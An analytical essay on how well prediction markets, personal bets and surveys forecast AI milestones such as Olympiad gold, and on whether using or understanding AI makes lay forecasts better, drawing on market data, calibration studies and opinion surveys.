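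## Bets and prediction markets on AI milestones

Around 12 July 2025, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave AI a 45% chance of winning gold by the end of the year. A week later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard, and the market probability jumped to 93%.

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders can change their positions as soon as news arrives. But a contract's price is only a rough guide to the event's probability, and the outcomes of several AI contracts have depended more on how the contracts were worded than on what AI could do.

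### From a price to a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price generally reflects how likely traders think the event is, as National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* explains. If a Yes contract costs 40¢ and the opposite contract, No, costs 60¢, a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 10¢ by buying Yes, as does one who thinks it has a 30% chance by buying No. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance.

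Fees and the wait for settlement make a contract's price a less exact estimate of the milestone's probability. Suppose Nadia can buy 100 one-year contracts on a milestone. The table assumes that she pays a $1 fee and could otherwise earn 4% on her money in a savings account.

| | Yes at 40¢ | No at 60¢ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| Fee | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Interest she gives up | $1.64 | $2.44 |
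| Total cost | $42.64 | $63.44 |
| Worth buying if she thinks the milestone's chance is | Above 42.6% | Below 36.6% |

If Nadia's estimate is between 36.6% and 42.6%, she should do nothing. A price of 40¢ is therefore consistent with any belief in that range. If the contract took three years to settle, the range would widen to 31–46%.

The wait for a payout matters most when a price is close to zero or $1. In Polymarket's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, one trader paid $99.90 for 100 No contracts to make a profit of ten cents. At 4% annual interest, $99.90 would earn that much in about nine days. Few people will bother to correct a price of 99.9¢, even if they think it should be 99¢ or 99.99¢.

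### Real money, play money and no money

Kalshi and Polymarket run markets for real money. Manifold's traders use a play currency called mana, so they risk only their standing on the site. Manifold also set up a version of its Olympiad market with cash prizes, but cancelled it. Metaculus combines its volunteers' forecasts without any trading, so someone can disagree with the crowd about 2040 without tying up money.

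People choose whether to take part in bets and prediction markets and which questions to bet on, so a market price is not a representative measure of public or expert opinion. The price also gives more weight to people who stake more. If nine traders with $10 each think an event unlikely and one with $1,000 thinks it likely, the price will mostly reflect the view of the trader with $1,000.

ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that Polymarket has more than 150,000 daily users, with growing numbers of high-frequency traders and AI trading bots. Few users trade on any one AI milestone. The 2025 Olympiad contract, which was large for an AI question, attracted 929 traders and about $1 million.

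Other AI markets are tiny. Before the 2025 Olympiad, four traders had set the price of Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025* at 26%. In June 2026, Yes traded at 82¢ in Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, where 99 people had traded about $6,000. In a market that small, one person with a few hundred dollars could move the price a lot.

### One Olympiad, several answers

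The Olympiad has the longest market record of any AI milestone. Manifold's main market on it opened in early 2022 and eventually drew about 2,900 traders.

| Date | Price of Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022, before and after one trader's bet | 58%, then 40% | 0.18, then 0.36 |
| Early 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |
| After OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025 | 93% | 0.005 |

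The price was much less accurate a week before the announcement than it had been months earlier. One likely reason is that traders could test only released models, and the systems that reached gold were unreleased. In early 2025, traders hoped that OpenAI's new reasoning models would do well on Olympiad problems, but a Manifold trader later complained that one of them, o3, "completely sucks at olympiads". According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company's gold result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised even many of its own researchers.

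A price of 45% may also have been reasonable. Both companies' systems solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more of the six had been that hard, the same systems would probably have missed gold and the sceptics would have won their bets.

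Contracts with different wording gave different answers about the same contest.

| Market | What counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Either of two named researchers accepts that AI won gold | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | People outside the company could already use the AI | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | One of two prize organisations shows that an AI has won its challenge | Yes at 0.1¢ in the last trades |

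People who bought Yes on Polymarket faced losing almost all their stake even though they were right about the technology. One of the two organisations Polymarket relied on, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source before the contest began, which ruled out both companies' systems. The 82¢ price for 2026 probably reflects the same problem. AI had already reached gold standard a year earlier, so much of the remaining 18% may have been doubt about whether Polymarket would count such a result.

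Traders on Manifold argued about the rules too, and had to predict Paul Christiano's judgement as well as the technology. Christiano was one of the two researchers whose decision would settle the market. In early 2025, one trader thought a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them, while another said the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 Olympiad would count. He also set a limit of 4.5 hours a day and barred companies from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best.

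### Leaderboards, release dates and thresholds

Many AI contracts are bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month. They usually settle according to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. For January 2026, traders could bet on the ranking with "style control", which adjusts for features such as length and formatting, or on the ranking without it, so the two bets could have different winners.

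In Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of January*, a tie went to the company that came first alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI. By June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June* broke ties by exact score, and alphabetically only if those scores were also equal. A price on these contracts is a forecast of votes on one website at one moment, so a company with the most capable model could lose because it released the model a day late.

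Contracts on release dates are even stricter. Polymarket's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released on November 17, 2025* attracted 448 traders and almost $500,000. An open beta would have counted as a release, but a closed one would not. Google released the model on 18 November, so a bet on the 17th paid nothing despite being only one day off.

Prices on benchmark thresholds can be hard to interpret because some contracts bundle several together. Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* paid out if none of five events happened between 19 September and the end of 2025. The five included a score of at least 90% on FrontierMath, at least 85% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, and more than 40% by GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The last trades, at 99.9¢, came too late to show much foresight, and even an early price couldn't have shown which of the five events traders thought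 most likely.

### Trading on inside knowledge

An AI company's staff often know its release dates in advance, so outsiders who bet on those dates may be trading against insiders. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In *Prediction markets*, The Deep View doubts that anyone would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars.

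OpenAI later dismissed an employee over such trades, according to Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem* (2026). The article also reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. This is suspicious but doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets, since people also open accounts when rumours spread.

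In the largest prediction-market insider trading case so far, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with fraud and money laundering for allegedly using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, 2026). The bets were on which searches would feature in Google's annual list, not on an AI milestone. According to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, the offence consists of breaching a duty to whoever supplied the information, such as an employer. Trading on one's own plans is not insider trading under this rule.

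Insiders make a prediction market's record look better than its traders' judgement deserves, because a price of 95% the night before a launch may come from one person who has read the announcement. Outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may also stop trading, leaving less money in markets on questions that no insider can answer. Some supporters of prediction markets welcome insiders because they move prices towards the truth. This may be right about the final hours before a release, but prices from months before the outcome are more useful for comparisons with surveys.

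### How accurate the record is

The published calibration studies of AI questions cover Metaculus, not the trading sites. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that the community's forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI had an average Brier score of 0.207. Critics had compared the forecasts to coin flips, which would score 0.25.

According to the study, 64 questions are too few to tell whether the community is well calibrated. In a simulation that treated the community's forecasts as perfectly calibrated and drew random outcomes from them, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with good calibration but doesn't establish it.

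Results were also mixed in Prieto's analysis of 69 resolved questions from the Metaculus AI tournament. Most of the questions asked for quantities, and Metaculus scores those forecasts by how much probability they put near the true value. Higher scores are better, and a forecast spread evenly over all the allowed values scores zero. Prieto found that about 70% of the forecasts beat zero, but the average score was 0.7, compared with 2.17 for quantity questions on the whole site.

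AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may have had too few people forecasting it. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that, early on, the median AI question had 12 predictions, compared with 39 for the median question on other subjects.

ACDC reports that 14% of Polymarket bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35¢ or less won. That could be about what the prices implied, because the group includes bets at 5¢ as well as 35¢, so the figure is not clear evidence that bettors were overconfident in long shots. It also covers bets on every subject, and most of the money on Polymarket has nothing to do with AI.

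### A date that keeps moving away

In a long-running Metaculus question on "weakly general AI", forecasters predict when a single system will pass four tests, including the SAT and a video game. The predicted date moved sharply earlier in April 2022 but has moved later since 2025.

| When Metaculus users forecast | Median date | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
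| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

Over 11 months, the median date moved 16 months later, while AI systems improved faster than LEAP's experts had expected. The question's rules could have caused this shift even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI progress.

The question requires one system to pass all four tests, so somebody has to run them. AI companies have little to gain from showing that a new model can pass a school exam or finish an old video game. A forecaster could believe that existing systems are good enough and still expect the question to stay open for years. If there is a 3% chance each month that somebody runs all the tests on one system and it passes, the median date will remain about 23 months away for as long as the question is open.

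The median forecast for Olympiad gold, by contrast, was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024, according to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The Olympiad takes place every summer and AI companies were eager to do well in it, so improvements in AI soon showed up in the results. Metaculus could separate the two explanations for its other question by also asking when a system will be able to pass the tests, whether or not anyone runs them.

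### Personal bets

The main Manifold market grew out of a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold in at least one International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

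Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of a gold medal and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano later agreed that a full doubling was too much, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

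Christiano conceded in 2025. Yudkowsky won, but his forecast was also poor. His 16% has a Brier score of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano's 8%. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and it didn't solve it. Shortly before the result, he wrote on Manifold that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, having competed at the Olympiad himself. He added that Yudkowsky had picked the subject on which they disagreed most. This kind of selection weakens personal bets as evidence in general, because people choose questions on which they expect their opponent to be wrong.

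The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Barnett bet that an AI would get A grades on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan argued in *AI Bet* that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped. Barnett paid Caplan $500 in advance, and the terms compensated Barnett for expected inflation.

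Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, according to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on his blog post about the exam. But on a new midterm that autumn, GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Two exams don't meet the bet's terms, and Barnett was careful not to claim victory after the first in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Still, Caplan's base rate led him to a poor forecast, since he had allowed six years for a change that took three months on the exam he started with.

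Gary Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Unlike the Olympiad bet, this one can't be settled by a single surprising result, but judges may have to decide whether AI's work meets the standard.

### Markets and surveys on the same question

Olympiad gold is the best case for comparing a market with a survey, because FRI asked the XPT's participants nearly the same question in 2022. Manifold's price of 40% early that year has a Brier score of 0.36, far better than the XPT experts' 0.835 and superforecasters' 0.955.

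The market deserves less credit than those scores suggest, because its price was high partly because betting against it meant locking up mana for years. The trader who pushed the price down from 58% to 40% still thought No was "a steal on the merits", but was put off by the wait. With loans or a shorter wait, that trader might have pushed the price closer to the XPT forecasts, and the market would have done worse.

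The forecasts also came from different months, and one event can't show which method is better. After three more years of news, the price was 45% in July 2025, hardly better than at the start. I think the comparison slightly favours markets on this question, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of real money, since Manifold's traders had none at stake. The real-money contract on the same contest doesn't resolve this either, because it finished near zero as a result of its rules.

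## Whether using or understanding AI improves lay forecasts

Members of the public who frequently use AI have different expectations of it from those who rarely do, but nobody appears to have checked whose forecasts are more accurate. Most studies instead compare the two groups' hopes, fears and willingness to use AI.

People who use AI a lot don't necessarily understand it or predict its progress well. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who did worse on a test of AI knowledge had used AI tools more often over the previous six months. Skilled forecasters may also lack experience with AI, since someone can have an excellent record of forecasting elections without ever having used a chatbot.

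### What frequent users expect

American workers who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job to technology within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Makridis reports this in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, based on four waves of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points, which is large given that in most waves only 3% to 4% of all workers thought such a loss very likely.

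By contrast, a survey by the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, found that workers who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to worry about its effect on their own career (*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*).

Both results could be right. Makridis compares frequent users with occasional ones, while the Economic Innovation Group compares all users with people who don't use AI, and occasional users may be the least worried. The questions also differ, and a worker could worry that AI will make their job duller or worse paid without expecting to lose it.

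Gallup found that 18% of employees thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years. Among those whose employer had adopted AI, the figure was 23%. The overall figure was 15% in 2025, according to Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026).

Frequent users' fears also depend on how their managers treat them. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Makridis found these differences even when he followed the same workers over time. A respectful manager doesn't change what AI can do, so the fear can't come only from seeing the technology up close. But good treatment may signal that a company plans to keep its staff.

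Makridis's basic comparison between frequent and occasional users has no such controls. He also found more fear in occupations where AI can do a larger share of the tasks. People in those occupations probably have more reason to use AI, so the job could explain both the use and the fear.

AI users are more hopeful than non-users about AI's effects in general. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) analyses an August 2024 survey of US adults, controlling for age, gender, race, education, income, location and political ideology. Users' odds of giving a more negative answer about AI's expected impact were about 42% lower than non-users'. If a non-user had a 35% chance of expecting a negative impact, an otherwise similar user would have a 24% chance. The difference was slightly larger than that between men and women. However, the question measures an attitude rather than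 a forecast.

Pew's 2025 survey allows an indirect comparison by age. Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively (61%, compared with about four in ten of the older group). But young and old people differ in many other ways, and people who have heard a lot about AI don't necessarily understand it.

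Pew's figures on use have a similar problem because they measure how often people think they interact with AI. About 46% of people with postgraduate degrees said they did so at least several times a day, compared with 20% of people with a high school education or less. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than use, since people would count a spam filter or a map app only if they knew it relied on AI.

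More Americans now feel informed about AI, and more expect it to cause job losses. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. These totals don't show whether the people who learned more also became more likely to expect job losses.

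The closest evidence on dated forecasts comes from AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them when there would be a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience. Researchers who used generative AI more often gave earlier dates, after controlling for age, gender, religiosity and politics. There is no agreed test for subjective experience, so it may never be possible to score those dates.

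### Why the link could run either way

People who expect a lot from AI have more reason to try it. Suppose 50 of 100 people expect rapid progress, and 30 of those 50 start using AI, compared with 10 of the other 50. Three-quarters of users will then expect rapid progress, compared with a third of non-users, even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

Studies differ on whether using AI is a cause or a result of what people know and think about it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) treats people's sense of generative AI's risks as a possible cause of their use of it. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) concludes that using AI increases awareness of it. Its survey found a correlation of 0.41 between frequency of use and awareness, and use was still the strongest predictor of awareness after adjusting for other factors. But the same correlation would appear if people who already knew more about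 AI chose to use it more.

Using AI may well improve lay forecasts. AI Impacts' 2022 respondents did badly partly because they didn't know what the best systems could already do, and a regular user is less likely to make that mistake. Use should help most with forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next few months.

Using AI could also make people's adoption forecasts worse. Frequent users report larger productivity gains than other workers, according to Gallup. If they assume everyone else will soon gain as much, they will expect AI to spread faster than it does. They may also misjudge their own gains, as the developers in METR's trial did.

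### What tested knowledge predicts

Many surveys ask people how well they understand AI, which may measure confidence more than knowledge. Tully and colleagues instead wrote a 25-question test and had AI models draft a 17-question one. The next table shows how answers in four of their studies varied with test scores.

| Participants | Outcome | Difference for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
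| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| The same 1,000 | Rating of what AI can do (1–7) | +0.07 |
| The same 1,000 | Fear of AI's effect on humanity (1–7) | −0.09 |

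People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable. Tully and colleagues attribute this keenness to a sense that AI is magical. Software that can judge a joke seems astonishing to someone who believes the task requires a sense of humour, but less impressive to someone who knows the software is matching patterns. But in their final study, people who knew more about AI were more willing to rely on it for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities.

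Most people wrongly expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully and colleagues asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, and between 64% and 74% of each group expected this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

The table includes willingness to use AI, past use and ratings of what AI can do, but no scored forecasts. The ratings, which covered tasks such as composing a song and piloting a plane, come closest to a test of accuracy, but Tully and colleagues had no correct answers to score them against. Still, the ratings suggest one reason the public might forecast less progress than experts do. If people who know less about AI underrate what it can already do, they may start their forecasts from too low a point. The American Marketing Association's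 *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that selling AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it, but the participants who knew least about AI rated its abilities lowest.

One of Tully and colleagues' measures does include an expectation. In a late 2021 poll across 27 countries, people said whether AI products would "profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years". People in countries with less AI expertise were more likely to agree. The poll also asked whether AI makes life easier, has more benefits than drawbacks and comes from companies people trust. Average agreement across the four statements was about six percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's expertise score, or just under four after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy.

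This is weak evidence about individuals. The expertise score counts things like AI job titles and online courses, so a country could score highly because of a small group of specialists while most of its people know little about AI. The deadline is in late 2026, but each respondent would have to decide what counts as a profound change.

Careless answers could explain part of the results for individuals. In the study of past use, the average answer was about 1.8 on the five-point scale, judging from Tully and colleagues' figures. Someone who ticked boxes at random would average 3 and do badly on the test, and so would look like a heavy user who knows little. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed a check on whether they were reading the questions.

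However, carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. The result for undergraduates held when Tully and colleagues excluded those who failed the check. The result for past use held when they controlled for technology readiness, desire for autonomy, gender and general knowledge. People who answered at random would also have done badly on the general knowledge test, which was multiple-choice too.

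### Forecasting skill and careless answers

Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless answers explain the gap between LEAP's public and its experts. For each question, they measured the correlation between people's accuracy in earlier studies and how much AI progress they forecast. If carelessness caused the gap, less accurate people should usually have forecast less progress.

The correlations were weak, and their direction depended on the subject.

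| Less accurate people forecast more | Less accurate people forecast less |
|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs | Investment in AI |
| A Millennium Prize Problem | AI companionship |
| AI's electricity use | |
| Driverless ride-hailing trips | |

The strongest correlation was 0.27, accounting for only about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts ranked. Leaving out the least accurate people would probably lower the public's forecast on driverless cars, moving it further from the experts', but raise it on AI companionship, narrowing the gap. Carelessness may therefore explain a little of the gap on some questions, but it can't be the general cause.

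Careless answers are also not necessarily low. Someone who picks a percentage at random will say 50% on average, far above the experts' 20% for driverless trips in 2030, while someone who barely changes the starting figure on the screen will answer close to 0.27%. Which kind of carelessness is more common may vary by question.

Any effect of carelessness would be hard to detect with this check because few careless people remained in the panel. Its members were practised volunteers, and FRI had already removed those who both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and wrote explanations of fewer than ten words on average. Scores from earlier studies also partly reflect luck, which weakens the correlations further. The result is good evidence about LEAP's public sample but weak evidence about people who rush through an ordinary opinion poll.

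It also doesn't show that skilled members of the public forecast AI better. Murphy and colleagues compared people's expectations while most of the outcomes were still unknown. They plan to compare the accuracy of experts and the public as questions resolve.

### How to measure the effect on accuracy

FRI could get a first answer with little extra work, because it already has general accuracy scores for some of LEAP's public sample. It could test these people's knowledge of AI, ask about their use of it, and then score their AI forecasts. The test and the question would have to come before the forecasts, because people tested a year later may have learned a lot in the meantime.

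Because Gallup surveys the same workers repeatedly, it could also check by 2028 whether those who expected in 2023 to lose their jobs within five years had lost them. Early evidence doesn't clearly show that frequent AI users forecast better. Tech workers who didn't use AI were more likely to be laid off, according to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*. But only 1% of all laid-off workers attributed their layoff to AI or automation, and they may not have known why their employer chose them.

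To test whether using or understanding AI *causes* people to forecast better, researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI and randomly give some of them a paid AI subscription with weekly tasks, some a course on how AI works, and the rest neither. Everyone would then forecast the same capability and adoption milestones for the following year, with the same background information and prizes for accuracy. The researchers would use a knowledge test to check whether the course increased understanding, and usage records to check whether the subscription increased use.

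The experiment would need to be fairly large. If people's average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the course improves the average by 0.01, it would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

They would also need to include some milestones that AI is likely to miss. Otherwise, a course that merely led people to raise all their forecasts could seem to improve their accuracy.
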